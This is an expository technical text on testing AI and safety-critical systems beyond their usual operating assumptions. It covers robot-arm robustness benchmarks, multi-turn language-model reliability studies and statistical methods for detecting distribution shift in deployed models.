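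The Therac-20 and Therac-25 have different envelopes. If the nurse types "e", goes back with the "up" key and changes it to "x", the Therac-20 remains safe because its hardware blocks the beam until the flattener is in place. The Therac-25 has no such hardware and can fire before the flattener is in place. Meira-Góes and colleagues changed the model of the Therac-25's software to ignore all keys after the "beam ready" message until the flattener was in place. The changed model had the same envelope as the Therac-20.

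They also analysed a pump that gives patients pain medicine. It stayed safe when the operator changed settings or switched it off early, but not when somebody unexpectedly unplugged it. A model of London's Oyster travel card tolerated no deviations from the normal way of tapping in and out.

The number of possible deviations grows exponentially with the number of transitions that could be added. An environment with 4 states and 2 actions has 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 possible transitions. If 4 of them already exist, the other 28 can be combined in 2<sup>28</sup>, or about 268 million, ways. An algorithm that skips redundant cases computed the envelope of the faulty Therac-25 in about 5 seconds, while the same algorithm without this shortcut hadn't finished after 5 minutes. The method considers only new transitions between known states, so it would miss a hazard that depends on an unlisted state.

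### Fewer simulations with a learned simulator

Search needs many simulations, and each can take tens of seconds. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number by training a *world model*, a network that predicts what happens next in a system. The model learns from the log of the controller's training, which records what the controller observed and did at every step. Given a new test condition, such as the shape of a road, it predicts several complete runs and turns them into a failure score. The tester then runs only the high-scoring conditions in the real simulator.

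They tried this on parking a car, keeping a simulated human figure upright and driving from camera images. Each method could run 50 conditions in the simulator. These are the average numbers of new failures found with the best search for each:

| Task | DreamTest | Best rival that also predicts failures | Best method without predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 | 5.7 |
| Human figure | 21.5 | 17.6 | 4.0 |
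| Driving | 12.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |

The advantage over the best rival was statistically significant for parking and driving but not for the human figure. One likely reason is that the figure's starting position largely determines whether it falls, so predicting the whole run adds little.

The results above use ten world models together. Each took about 20 minutes to train for two of the tasks and an hour for driving. Once they were trained, ranking 3,000 conditions took about 30 seconds. Simulating all 3,000 at 30 seconds each would take 25 hours.

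A failure counted as new unless all the numbers describing its condition matched those of a recorded failure after rounding to four decimal places. A tiny change in one number could therefore make a failure count as new, so Xu and colleagues also grouped failures by how the run unfolded. On the driving task, one search made slight changes to failures from the log. It found an average of 36.8 failures in 50 simulations, but 33 were exact repeats, and the new ones fell into only about one group. A search that ranked fresh conditions found 12.2 new failures in about five groups.

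Old logs also may not show how the finished controller behaves, because it was still learning when they were recorded. When Xu and colleagues reran recorded driving conditions with the finished controller, 10% of the outcomes changed. A tester should rerun a logged failure with the finished controller before counting it.

The method finds failures but doesn't look for the smallest deviation, so a tester who wants that still has to include the size of the deviation in the search. Its predictions also depend on what varied during training. On a measure where 1 is perfect, its ranking scored 0.203 for parking from starting positions beyond the training range, compared with 0.083 for the best rival. For parking spaces absent from training, the scores were 0.067 and 0.058, a difference that could be chance. If the brakes always worked normally in the training log, the world model will probably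 help little with testing weak brakes, and the tester will need to go back to the simulator.

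## Worked tests of robot control models and language models

Benchmark designers have tested many robot and language models under looser operating assumptions. Their published scores save a tester work, but the tester still has to judge how those scores apply to the conditions a particular system will meet.

### A robot arm under seven changed conditions

A *vision-language-action model* receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. LIBERO, a 2023 benchmark, tests these models on 40 simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. A high LIBERO score depends on several unstated assumptions, for example that the camera stays in its usual place and the arm starts from its usual pose.

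Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, loosened seven of these assumptions one at a time:

| Condition | Change | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | Up to twice as far away, shifted around the scene within cones of 15° to 75°, or turned by 2° to 10° | 1,599 |
| Starting pose of the arm | Joint positions shifted by 0.1 to 0.5 (presumably radians) | 1,550 |
| Wording | Instructions with added chatter, indirect names for objects or extra reasoning | 1,537 |
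| Lighting | Different colour, direction, highlights or shadows | 1,142 |
| Background | New textures on walls, floor or table | 1,076 |
| Sensor noise | Blur, fog or distortion as if through textured glass | 1,601 |
| Object layout | Extra objects, or the target object moved | 1,525 |

The 2025 models did worst when the viewpoint or starting pose changed. One of them, π<sub>0</sub>, succeeded in 94.2% of ordinary runs, but in only 13.8% of runs with a changed viewpoint and 6.0% of runs with a changed starting pose.

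Changes in lighting usually did less harm, at least to models with a second camera on the robot's wrist. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three of these models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs, but they almost always failed when both cameras were blacked out. A declaration that allows changes in lighting should therefore require a working wrist camera.

### Equal averages with different weaknesses

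A year later, scores were higher but just as uneven. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a version of the ABot-M0 model on LIBERO and tested it on LIBERO-Plus without further training. It succeeded in 1,935 of 2,000 ordinary runs (96.75%) and on 8,027 of the 10,030 variants (80.03%). *ΔWAM* (2026) introduces a model that also learns how its actions change the scene, and compares it with π<sub>0.5</sub>, the successor to π<sub>0</sub>.

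The table gives success rates in percent. The first two columns are for OpenVLA-OFT, a 2025 model, before and after Fei and colleagues trained it on extra variations.

| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, extra training | ABot-M0 (Ma and colleagues) | ΔWAM | π<sub>0.5</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 55.6 | 92.8 | 65.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |
| Starting pose | 21.7 | 30.3 | 60.8 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
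| Wording | 81.0 | 85.8 | 83.9 | 91.2 | 85.6 |
| Lighting | 92.7 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 86.8 | 96.9 |
| Background | 91.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.6 |
| Sensor noise | 78.6 | 89.3 | 90.2 | 96.4 | 89.7 |
| Object layout | 68.7 | 77.6 | 79.1 | 58.4 | 85.7 |
| Reported total | 67.9 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 87.8 | 85.7 |

ABot-M0 and OpenVLA-OFT with extra training have almost the same total score, 80.0% and 79.5%. But OpenVLA-OFT scores 27 points higher when the viewpoint changes and 30 points lower when the starting pose changes, so the totals give little basis for choosing between them.

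Which model is better depends on how often each condition changes in use. Suppose that in a workshop the arm starts from a new pose in 90% of runs and somebody has moved the camera in the other 10%. ΔWAM would succeed in about 93% of runs and π<sub>0.5</sub> in 77%. If the camera had moved in 90% of runs and the pose were new in 10%, ΔWAM would succeed in 64% and π<sub>0.5</sub> in 76%.

Reported totals also need checking against the category scores. *ΔWAM* defines its total as all successes divided by all variants tested. Weighting its seven category scores by the number of variants per category in LIBERO-Plus gives 82.8%, not the reported 87.8%. The same calculation for π<sub>0.5</sub> gives 85.6%, close to the reported 85.7%. Unless ΔWAM's test used a different mix of variants, π<sub>0.5</sub> has the higher total.

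### Why the conditions cannot be ranked

ABot-M0 scored 60.8% with changed starting poses and 94.9% with changed lighting. Ma and colleagues warn that the categories differ in difficulty, so this gap does not by itself show that the model is more sensitive to pose than to light. There is no common scale for comparing degrees of camera movement with changes in lamp colour. Fei and colleagues call their changes modest, but some of them put the camera at twice its usual distance. The viewpoint scores would probably have been higher if they had stopped at 1.1 times that distance.

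They also filtered the variants. They started with 2,000 per condition, removed those that all or most of their models solved, and balanced the rest. This removed 46% of the background variants but only 20% of the viewpoint variants. The remaining variants aren't a random sample of possible changes, and viewpoint counts for more in the total than background does.

A condition can also be hard in one benchmark and easy in another. ΔWAM's worst score on LIBERO-Plus was 58.4%, for object layout. On RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, which changes the same seven conditions for two-armed robots, it scored 91.3% for layout.

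Comparisons between models under one condition are safer, because every model is tested on the same variants. For a particular robot, the tester can also measure success against the physical size of the change. The five difficulty levels in LIBERO-Plus don't measure that size, because they are based on how many of four reference models solved a variant. A tester who knows that the camera mounting can slip by up to 5° should test at 1°, 3° and 5°, with repeated runs at each.

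Repeated runs matter because a single run can't show whether the robot handles a particular variant reliably. Ma and colleagues planned only one run per variant, but their records happened to contain duplicate results for 101 variants, and three of these had both a success and a failure. The total stays between 80.01% and 80.04% whichever of the conflicting results are counted.

### When rewording makes no difference

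OpenVLA-OFT had apparently learned to recognise tasks from the picture, which would explain why its performance fell relatively little when the instructions changed. Fei and colleagues tested whether the small drop reflected an understanding of language by giving the model no instruction at all. On the set of LIBERO tasks that differ in the object to pick up, its success rate barely changed. When they then asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero. In one run the instruction asked for butter, but the arm picked up the alphabet soup from the original task.

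A test in which the right behaviour stays the same therefore needs a companion test in which the right behaviour changes. For example, a robot should make the same movement when "pick up the soup" is reworded, but a different movement when "soup" is replaced with "butter".

Another model performed equally well when instructions were reworded, and for a better reason. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) puts a planner in front of the controller. The planner turns each instruction into a skill and an object, so the controller receives the same command however the user phrases it. The success rate was 88.6% with and without rewording. It fell to 9.8% when the camera viewpoint changed, because the controller had learned to link positions in the picture to arm movements, and that link holds only for the training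 viewpoint. The wording result applies to the planner and controller together, so a tester who replaces the planner has to repeat the wording test.

### Two changes at once

Fei and colleagues also applied changes in pairs to OpenVLA-OFT, leaving out wording, with 2,000 runs for each pair. Let *s*<sub>0</sub> be the success rate in ordinary conditions, *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> the rates under each change alone, and *s*<sub>12</sub> the rate under both. If each change removes the same fraction of successes whether or not the other is present, then

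*s*<sub>12</sub> = *s*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>2</sub> / *s*<sub>0</sub>.

For example, if the success rate is 96% in ordinary conditions, 72% under one change and 64% under the other, the formula predicts 48% under both together. The paper's own measure is a covariance calculated over successful runs, and it is negative exactly when the real rate falls below this prediction. The values were consistently negative, so multiplying the separate scores would have overestimated this model's success rate under both changes, even though the prediction already allows for both losses.

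### After training on the variations

To test whether training helps, Fei and colleagues replayed LIBERO's recorded arm movements in altered scenes and kept more than 20,000 successful runs as training data. After training, success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% when the viewpoint changed, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the arm's starting pose changed. The new data varied the viewpoint but not the starting pose. Replaying movements doesn't easily produce data for new starting poses, because a recorded movement still works when the camera moves but may miss the object when the arm starts somewhere else.

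The 92.8% score is encouraging for an operator whose camera sometimes moves, but it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar viewpoints in general, because the training angles differed from the test angles by only 5°. As with ImageNet-C, training moved the test largely inside the training distribution. The extra data did not include new starting poses, so the starting-pose score still measures performance under a kind of change the data didn't cover. That score suggests that training on new viewpoints helped only a little with new poses.

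### Which robot assumptions to keep

Suppose the requirement is a 90% success rate. For the version of ABot-M0 that Ma and colleagues tested, the fixed viewpoint, fixed starting pose and usual object layout are necessary assumptions. Success was 79.1% when the layout changed. The operator could drop the assumptions of fixed lighting and background within the ranges tested. With sensor noise, the model succeeded on 90.2% of 1,601 variants. That result is inconclusive, because its 95% interval is about 89% to 92% even if the variants are treated as independent.

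ΔWAM needs a different declaration, which could omit the fixed starting pose but must include the fixed viewpoint and layout. Given its 86.8%, the declaration must also include the usual lighting. Neither model's declaration should drop the assumption about wording until that model has also passed a test with a changed target.

### Easy questions asked more than once

Language models are usually tested on the assumption that a task arrives once, complete and in one wording. In use, people rephrase their requests, ask again and add details later.

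*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of stability that can't be told apart from a single score. *Sampling stability* is agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt, and *perturbation stability* is agreement between versions of the prompt that differ only in irrelevant details. If a model answers one version correctly four times out of four and another incorrectly four times out of four, the wording matters. If it answers both correctly three times out of four, the mixed results are probably due to chance variation between runs.

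*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests both kinds together on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 prompts, in 136 families of four closely related prompts each. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and each got at least one correct answer in every family. When a family counted only if the model was consistently right across repeats and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. Among the 12 models in the main comparison, the lowest score by this rule was 18.6%, although all 12 got at least one correct answer in 98.5% or more of the families.

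In this test, unlike on LIBERO-Plus, the pass criterion became stricter when the conditions changed. A model that is right on 97% of independent tries gets four in a row right only 89% of the time, even if all four prompts are equally easy. The drop from about 97% to 86% therefore doesn't show that the variants were harder. The drop still matters when every answer must be right. At 97% accuracy per step, a job with 20 independent steps would finish without an error only 54% of the time.

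The exam's results also can't be used to estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because a seed question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and a failure would look absurd. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less on visual perception than on text. A tester whose system receives only text should look at the text results separately.

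### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested the assumption that an instruction is complete at the start. They split 600 instructions, each with a known way of checking the answer, into pieces. In one school problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long Jay needs to get ready, and gives the rate, the target and the melting in later messages.

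The right answer is 5 hours, because 8 snowballs melt each hour, leaving Jay a net gain of 12. A model that answers before receiving the last piece of the problem, which mentions the melting, will give 3 hours and must then replace that answer.

Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out, so the model could make several attempts. A manual check of several hundred conversations found that simulation errors disadvantaged the tested model in fewer than 2% of them.

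To find out which assumption mattered, Laban and colleagues presented each instruction in its original form, as a list of all its pieces in one message, and one piece at a time. The list changes the wording but keeps the instruction complete. When the pieces are sent separately, the model starts without the full instruction. They ran each version ten times on 15 models, producing more than 200,000 conversations that covered code, database queries, calls to other software, maths, table captions and summaries.

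The models kept 95.1% of their original performance on average when they received the information as a list, but only 61% when they received it in separate messages. The loss therefore comes mainly from receiving the information gradually. Three smaller models lost 8% to 14% with the list alone, so the wording affected them too.

For each instruction, Laban and colleagues also calculated aptitude, the 90th percentile of the ten scores, and unreliability, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When the instructions came in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability more than doubled. The models could often still solve the task, but much less consistently. Unreliability has to be read alongside aptitude, because a model that fails all ten runs has an unreliability of zero.

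Two messages were enough to cause the problem in a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Setting the randomness of both the user and the tested model to its minimum still left an unreliability of about 30 points. Laban and colleagues then tried restating the information, on four of the six tasks:

| How the instruction arrives | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original, in one message | 93.0% | 86.8% |
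| List of pieces, in one message | 90.9% | 84.4% |
| One piece per message | 59.1% | 50.4% |
| One piece per message, with every earlier piece repeated | 65.3% | 61.8% |
| One piece per message, then all of them restated at the end | 76.6% | 66.5% |

The second and last rows both end with a message that contains all the details. They differ only in whether an earlier conversation precedes that message, and GPT-4o scores 14 points lower when one does. This fits the explanation that models guess at missing details early and then rely too much on their own wrong answers. It also suggests that collecting the details and sending them as one message in a new conversation would help, though the table doesn't test this directly.

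### Later results on conversations

Later studies confirm the problem, though its size varies. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports a drop of at least 31% on maths problems delivered in pieces. Special training then closed 75% to 100% of the gap, so training can relax this assumption, as it can the robot's fixed viewpoint. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested question answering with retrieved documents and found that unreliability rose in all ten models, but only by 5.1 to 7.8 points.

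The ranking of two models can also reverse when the test conditions change. *SCB* (2026) ran a similar test on systems that listen and speak. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 85.0% on complete questions and 55.0% on questions given in pieces, while GPT-4o Realtime scored 70.0% and 76.6%. Someone choosing by the score on complete questions would have picked the worse system for conversation.

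Results on more recent models are harder to interpret. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which used real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the next. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% on opening requests to 68.6% on the second follow-up. Neither study tests the same task both given all at once and split across turns, so the follow-ups may simply have been harder. *ToolTurns* also warns that its automatic judge isn't given the evidence from earlier requests, which could affect the scores.

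Nobody appears to have directly repeated the 2025 comparison on the leading models of late 2026, but a tester can do so cheaply. Taking 100 instructions from the intended use, delivering each in three forms and running each form ten times requires 3,000 conversations. Laban and colleagues spent about $5,000 on more than 200,000 conversations, so at their prices this test would cost about $75.

### Which language-model assumptions to keep

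The models that Laban and colleagues tested can only be relied on under the assumption that they receive the complete instruction. A system built on one of them should gather the details before asking for an answer, unless its own test shows that training has removed the weakness. The larger models didn't need the original wording, since they did almost as well with a plain list. This applies to average accuracy on those tasks. Where every answer has to be right, the results of Kelly and colleagues mean that the developer can't assume one correct answer will be followed by another, even on an easy question. The developer should either test for consistency or add a check on each answer.

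## Checking from incoming data whether the assumptions still hold

An assumption can be true when a regulator approves a system and false a year later, because a sensor has aged or different people have started to use the system. Hodge and colleagues therefore count monitoring as part of deployment, together with a plan for responding to alarms. The operator has many inputs and model outputs to check, but often few or no correct answers to compare the outputs with. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs assess one input at a time. Tests on whole batches can also detect a change in the mix of inputs when each input looks ordinary on its own.

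### One limit or one frequency

When an assumption gives a range, such as "20 to 50 metres", the tester compares every reading with the two limits. One reliable reading outside the range refutes a claim that the system never operates there. A claim about how often a condition occurs takes more data to refute, because a batch can be unusual by chance.

Suppose an operator declares that 5% of a camera's pictures show night scenes, but the real share is 8%. If the declared share were correct, 480 independent pictures would include 24 night scenes on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.8. A test at the 5% level raises an alarm if the count is 34 or more, or 14 or fewer. At the real share of 8%, the count averages about 38 and reaches 34 or more about 80% of the time.

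Frames from one flight aren't independent, so the tester should count 480 flights instead of 480 frames. The period matters too, because 8% in December may be consistent with 5% over the year. With a million independent pictures, the test would also flag a true share of 5.1%, though the difference from 5% probably doesn't matter in practice. Declaring "at most 6%" avoids that problem because the tester then tests against 6%.

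### Many checks and repeated looks

A check at the 5% level raises a false alarm on 5% of batches when the assumption is true. An operator who runs 20 such checks a day will average about one false alarm a day even if every assumption holds. If the checks are independent, 64% of days will have at least one.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of checks, so each of the 20 checks has a 0.25% chance of a false alarm. The chance of any false alarm that day is then at most 5%, whether or not the checks are independent. The correction also makes real changes harder to notice. With 480 pictures, the chance of noticing the extra night scenes falls from 80% to about 50%, and the tester needs roughly 870 pictures to get back to 80%.

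Some popular alarm rules have no stated false alarm rate. The *population stability index*, common in credit scoring, divides a quantity into bins and computes Σ (*p*<sub>*i*</sub> − *q*<sub>*i*</sub>) ln(*p*<sub>*i*</sub>/*q*<sub>*i*</sub>), where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> and *q*<sub>*i*</sub> are the shares of the old and new data in bin *i*. By convention, a value above 0.2 is an alarm. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, drew 30 daily batches from the reference data, so every alarm was false. The index raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on an average of 12 days with 150 records, on 1.6 days with 200, and on no days with 300.

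This experiment was small and used one dataset, but the result for the smallest batches follows from arithmetic. With ten equally full bins and a large reference set, chance alone gives a batch of *n* records an average index of about 9/*n*. For 50 records that is 0.18, just below the alarm limit.

Correcting for the 20 checks within a day still leaves up to a 5% chance of a false alarm each day, so the chance of at least one over 30 independent days can reach 79%. Repeatedly testing a growing set of data also makes false alarms more likely. If a tester repeats a 5% test after each of ten equal batches, using all the data so far, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) points to two standard corrections for a fixed number of planned looks. Pocock's rule applies the same stricter level at every look, about 1.6% for five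 looks. The O'Brien–Fleming rule requires very strong evidence at the early looks and becomes less strict towards the end.

A monitor that runs for years has no fixed end point at which to test an assumption, so it needs a different method, which statisticians describe as betting against the assumption. For the night pictures, the operator starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 8/5 after each night picture and by 92/95 after each other picture. If the declared 5% share of night pictures is right, the average factor is 0.05 × 8/5 + 0.95 × 92/95 = 1, so the stake has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The operator can therefore check the stake after every picture and raise an alarm at 20, with the same 5% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the real share is 8%, the stake reaches 20 after about 400 pictures on average.

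That bet works well for detecting a rise to 8%. If the share rises only to 6%, the stake tends to shrink and the test may never raise an alarm, so the choice of bet matters as much as the threshold.

### Comparing two batches

The assumption "patients like those in the training data" covers dozens of measurements and the relations between them, so no single count can check it. A *two-sample test* compares a reference batch with a new one and calculates how often two batches from the same source would differ at least as much as these do.

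For one measured quantity, such as brightness, the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* finds the brightness level at which the share of darker pictures differs most between the two batches. To be significant at the 5% level, that difference must exceed about 19 percentage points with 100 pictures in each batch, or about 6 points with 1,000. A tester can run the test on each of several quantities and apply the Bonferroni correction, but will miss a change that affects only the relation between two quantities.

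*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares all the quantities at once. It needs a measure of similarity between two inputs, called a kernel. A common choice is κ(*x*, *x*′) = exp(−‖*x* − *x*′‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 as they move apart. For a reference batch of *m* inputs *x* and a new batch of *n* inputs *x*′, the estimate is

MMD² = 1/(*m*² − *m*) Σ<sub>*i*≠*j*</sub> κ(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *x*<sub>*j*</sub>) + 1/(*n*² − *n*) Σ<sub>*i*≠*j*</sub> κ(*x*′<sub>*i*</sub>, *x*′<sub>*j*</sub>) − (2/*mn*) Σ<sub>*i*,*j*</sub> κ(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *x*′<sub>*j*</sub>).

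The formula adds the average similarities within the two batches and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If both batches come from the same source, inputs are about as similar across batches as within them, so the result is close to zero.

Suppose a reference batch contains the values 0 and 1, and a new batch contains 2 and 3. The median distance between pairs of these four values is 1.5, and testers often use the median as σ. The similarity within each batch is then 0.51, the average similarity between the batches is 0.16, and MMD² is 0.51 + 0.51 − 2 × 0.16 = 0.70. To judge whether this MMD² is large, the tester pools the values, repeatedly splits them at random into two new batches, and recalculates MMD² each time. Four values can be split into two batches of two in only three ways, and the other two splits give −0.07 and −0.63. The original split gives the highest value,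 but a random split would match it one time in three, so the evidence of a difference is weak. Real tests need far more inputs, and the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the batch size.

The tester can also train a *domain classifier* to tell the two batches apart, using half of each batch for training and the rest for testing. If the batches have the same source, the classifier's expected accuracy is 50%. On 200 held-out inputs, half from each batch, it would have to get at least 115 right for a significant result at the 5% level. The tester can also see what changed by looking at the inputs that the classifier labels as new with the highest confidence. However, half the data go into training, so the test is weak when there are few inputs.

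The method that takes the least computation compares the deployed model's outputs on incoming data with its outputs on data that met the assumptions. For example, a classifier of ten kinds of object gives ten probabilities for each picture, and the tester can run a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the probabilities for each kind. The method misses any change in the inputs that leaves the distribution of outputs the same.

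### The 2019 benchmark

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these methods on handwritten digits and small colour photographs in *Failing Loudly*. They simulated ten kinds of shift, including noise, rotation, images altered to mislead the model and the removal of images from one class. They varied the share of affected images from 10% to 100% and repeated each test on five random splits of the data. The table shows how often each method detected a shift at the 5% significance level, by the number of new images.

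| Method | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's class probabilities, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on images compressed by an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on every pixel | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Counts of the model's predicted classes | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |

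The model's class probabilities gave the best results overall and take no extra computation. They were much more informative than the predicted classes alone, because the probability of the predicted class can fall without changing the prediction.

These averages combine easy and hard shifts. The best method detected 54% of large shifts with 20 images, but needed 10,000 to detect the same share of small ones. When the only change was that some images of one class were missing, it detected the shift 7% of the time with 200 images and 40% with 1,000. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the assumptions still hold, unless the tester knows what size of shift the monitor could have detected with that many inputs.

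### When a real shift does no harm

The tests can also detect shifts that don't harm the model's performance. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between the official training and test sets of the digit collection, which are supposed to be random samples from the same source. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. The *p*-value was 2.7 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, far below the corrected limit of about 6 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, but the difference doesn't harm the classifier. With another collection, they trained a model on objects seen from one side and tested it on objects seen from the other. The shift was obvious, but the model still performed well.

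A *harmful shift* lowers the model's performance. To detect one, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the inputs that the domain classifier most confidently classifies as new, then checking the model's predictions on them. This requires labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the inputs. But the model can do poorly on these most unusual inputs even if it does well on the other 99%, so the check can warn of a harmful shift but can't estimate overall accuracy.

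### Looking for disagreement

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces Detectron, a method that needs no labels for the new inputs. Detectron tries to train a second model that does as well as the deployed one on the original data but gives different answers on the new batch. No such model should exist if the training data determine the right answers for inputs like these, so if one is easy to find, the deployed model's answers on the new batch are partly arbitrary.

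1. The program trains a new model of the same type on the original training data, with a small reward for each new input on which it contradicts the deployed model.
2. It keeps the reward small enough that contradicting the model on the whole new batch is worth less than one correct training example. With 50 new inputs, each contradiction counts 1/51.
3. It removes the inputs on which the two models now disagree and trains another model on the rest, up to five in all.
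4. It records the share of the batch on which any of the new models disagreed.
5. It does the same with 100 random batches of familiar data, and raises an alarm if the new batch has a higher share than 95 of them.

A variant measures how uncertain the group of models as a whole is on each input. The table shows the share of shifted batches detected at a 5% false alarm rate by this variant, by the best of seven competing methods in each column, and by the comparison of model outputs that did well in the 2019 benchmark.

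| Method and batch size | New photographs of the same ten classes | Tissue slides from another hospital | Heart patients from other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, 10 inputs | 35% | 97% | 45% |
| Best rival, 10 inputs | 33% | 42% | 15% |
| Model outputs, 10 inputs | 7% | 16% | 13% |
| Detectron, 50 inputs | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Best rival, 50 inputs | 74% | 89% | 98% |
| Model outputs, 50 inputs | 12% | 87% | 46% |

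Detectron's advantage is clearest with ten inputs on the medical data, which suits a hospital that sees few patients of a given kind. But the models did worse on all three shifted populations, so these experiments can't show whether Detectron raises false alarms when a shift is harmless. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) improves the reward for disagreement when there are more than two classes. The new reward significantly improved shift detection at every batch size on the heart data, which has five levels of severity.

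Detectron also needs continued access to the training data, which privacy rules may forbid in a hospital. Its successor D3M, described in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025), needs neither stored training data nor retraining. Its developers train the network's last layer to represent a range of plausible settings instead of one. In use, the program draws many settings at random from this range, finds the one that disagrees most with the average answer, and compares that disagreement with disagreements recorded on familiar data. Because only the last layer varies, the random versions of the network mostly agree with each other, so Nguyen and colleagues had to add randomness to the versions' answers.

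### Testing for a drop in accuracy

Pouget and colleagues address the operator's question more directly by estimating the model's accuracy on the new data. Their filter uses 12 measurements of the model's output, such as its highest probability and the gap between its top two answers. A small second model, trained on labelled data, uses these measurements to estimate the probability that the first model's answer to each new input is correct. The average of these probabilities is the estimated accuracy.

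The filter returns "suitable" only if the data show that accuracy has not fallen by more than a chosen margin. Otherwise it returns "inconclusive", which is the result when a batch is too small. An ordinary test for a difference would pass a small batch because there would be too little data to reveal a problem.

Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images with a margin of zero. In about 8,400 of them, accuracy was more than 3 percentage points lower on the new data, and the filter never marked the model as suitable. When accuracy was more than 3 points higher, the filter marked the model as suitable at least 80% of the time. The experiments recombine 46 batches of new images and three trained models, so they are far from independent, and the absence of wrong approvals is weaker evidence than it would be from 8,400 independent experiments.

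The filter depends on the second model being as well calibrated on the new data as on the old. Suppose the margin is 2 points, and the second model overestimates accuracy by 1 point on the old data and by 4 on the new. If the true accuracy on the old data is 90%, the second model estimates 91%. The lowest acceptable accuracy on the new data is then 88%, which the second model estimates as 92%. The filter should therefore require the new estimate to be at least 1 point higher than the old one, instead of allowing it to be 2 points lower. Measuring the 4-point error requires labeling a small sample of the new data.

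### Watching a stream

A program can test assumptions continuously by betting against them. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a model's errors. When the right answer to a new input arrives, the program ranks the size of the model's error among its errors on earlier data. While nothing changes, every rank is equally likely. The program bets against this, and its stake grows when large errors become common.

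A harmless change in the inputs can also disturb the ranks, so WATCH gives more weight to earlier inputs that resemble the new ones. When Prinster and colleagues slightly brightened fewer than half of a stream of photographs, an unweighted monitor raised an alarm and WATCH did not. When they strongly brightened 70% of the photographs, WATCH also raised an alarm.

A second monitor that tracks only the inputs helps to explain an alarm. If only this second monitor reacts, the inputs have changed but the model still handles them. If both react, the inputs have probably changed too much for the model to handle. If only the main monitor reacts, the inputs look the same as before, so the relation between input and right answer has probably changed. When the inputs and the relation change together, both monitors react, and the tester may wrongly attribute the alarm to the inputs alone.

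Prinster and colleagues also deliberately changed the relation in three datasets, on medical spending, bicycle hire and superconductors. With the chance of ever raising a false alarm limited to 1%, WATCH detected the change after an average of 116, 190 and 173 inputs, respectively. An older method that tracks the error rate took 537, 603 and 803.

The advantage shrinks if the operator instead limits the *average run length*, the average number of inputs before a false alarm. With an average run length of 20,000 inputs, WATCH took 102, 156 and 143 inputs, and the older method took 111, 154 and 193. For a system that receives one labelled input a second, that setting allows a false alarm about every five and a half hours.

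WATCH needs the right answer to every input it checks. Two methods from 2026 reduce that demand.

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to monitor text and images without labels or advance knowledge of what will change. At each step, the program estimates when the stream changed, trains a classifier to tell inputs before that point from those after it, and bets that the next input will look like the later ones. In the experiments, a reference set of 30 inputs was enough to control false alarms. In one version, a language model generates yes-or-no questions about what changed. When the share of restaurant reviews mentioning ambiance rose from 52% to 88%, this version found the right question and detected the change fastest. A fixed monitor aimed at ambiance was slow because example sentences about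 ambiance were a poor guide to how reviews that mention it differ from those that don't.

Another test applied the method at a San Francisco hospital, to notes drafted by an AI scribe before and after a known update. The adaptive monitors correctly detected the change, and did so sooner than the fixed ones. The change was beneficial. The suggested questions showed that doctors needed to restructure the drafts or delete unnecessary material less often after the update, and many of the doctors said that the notes had improved.

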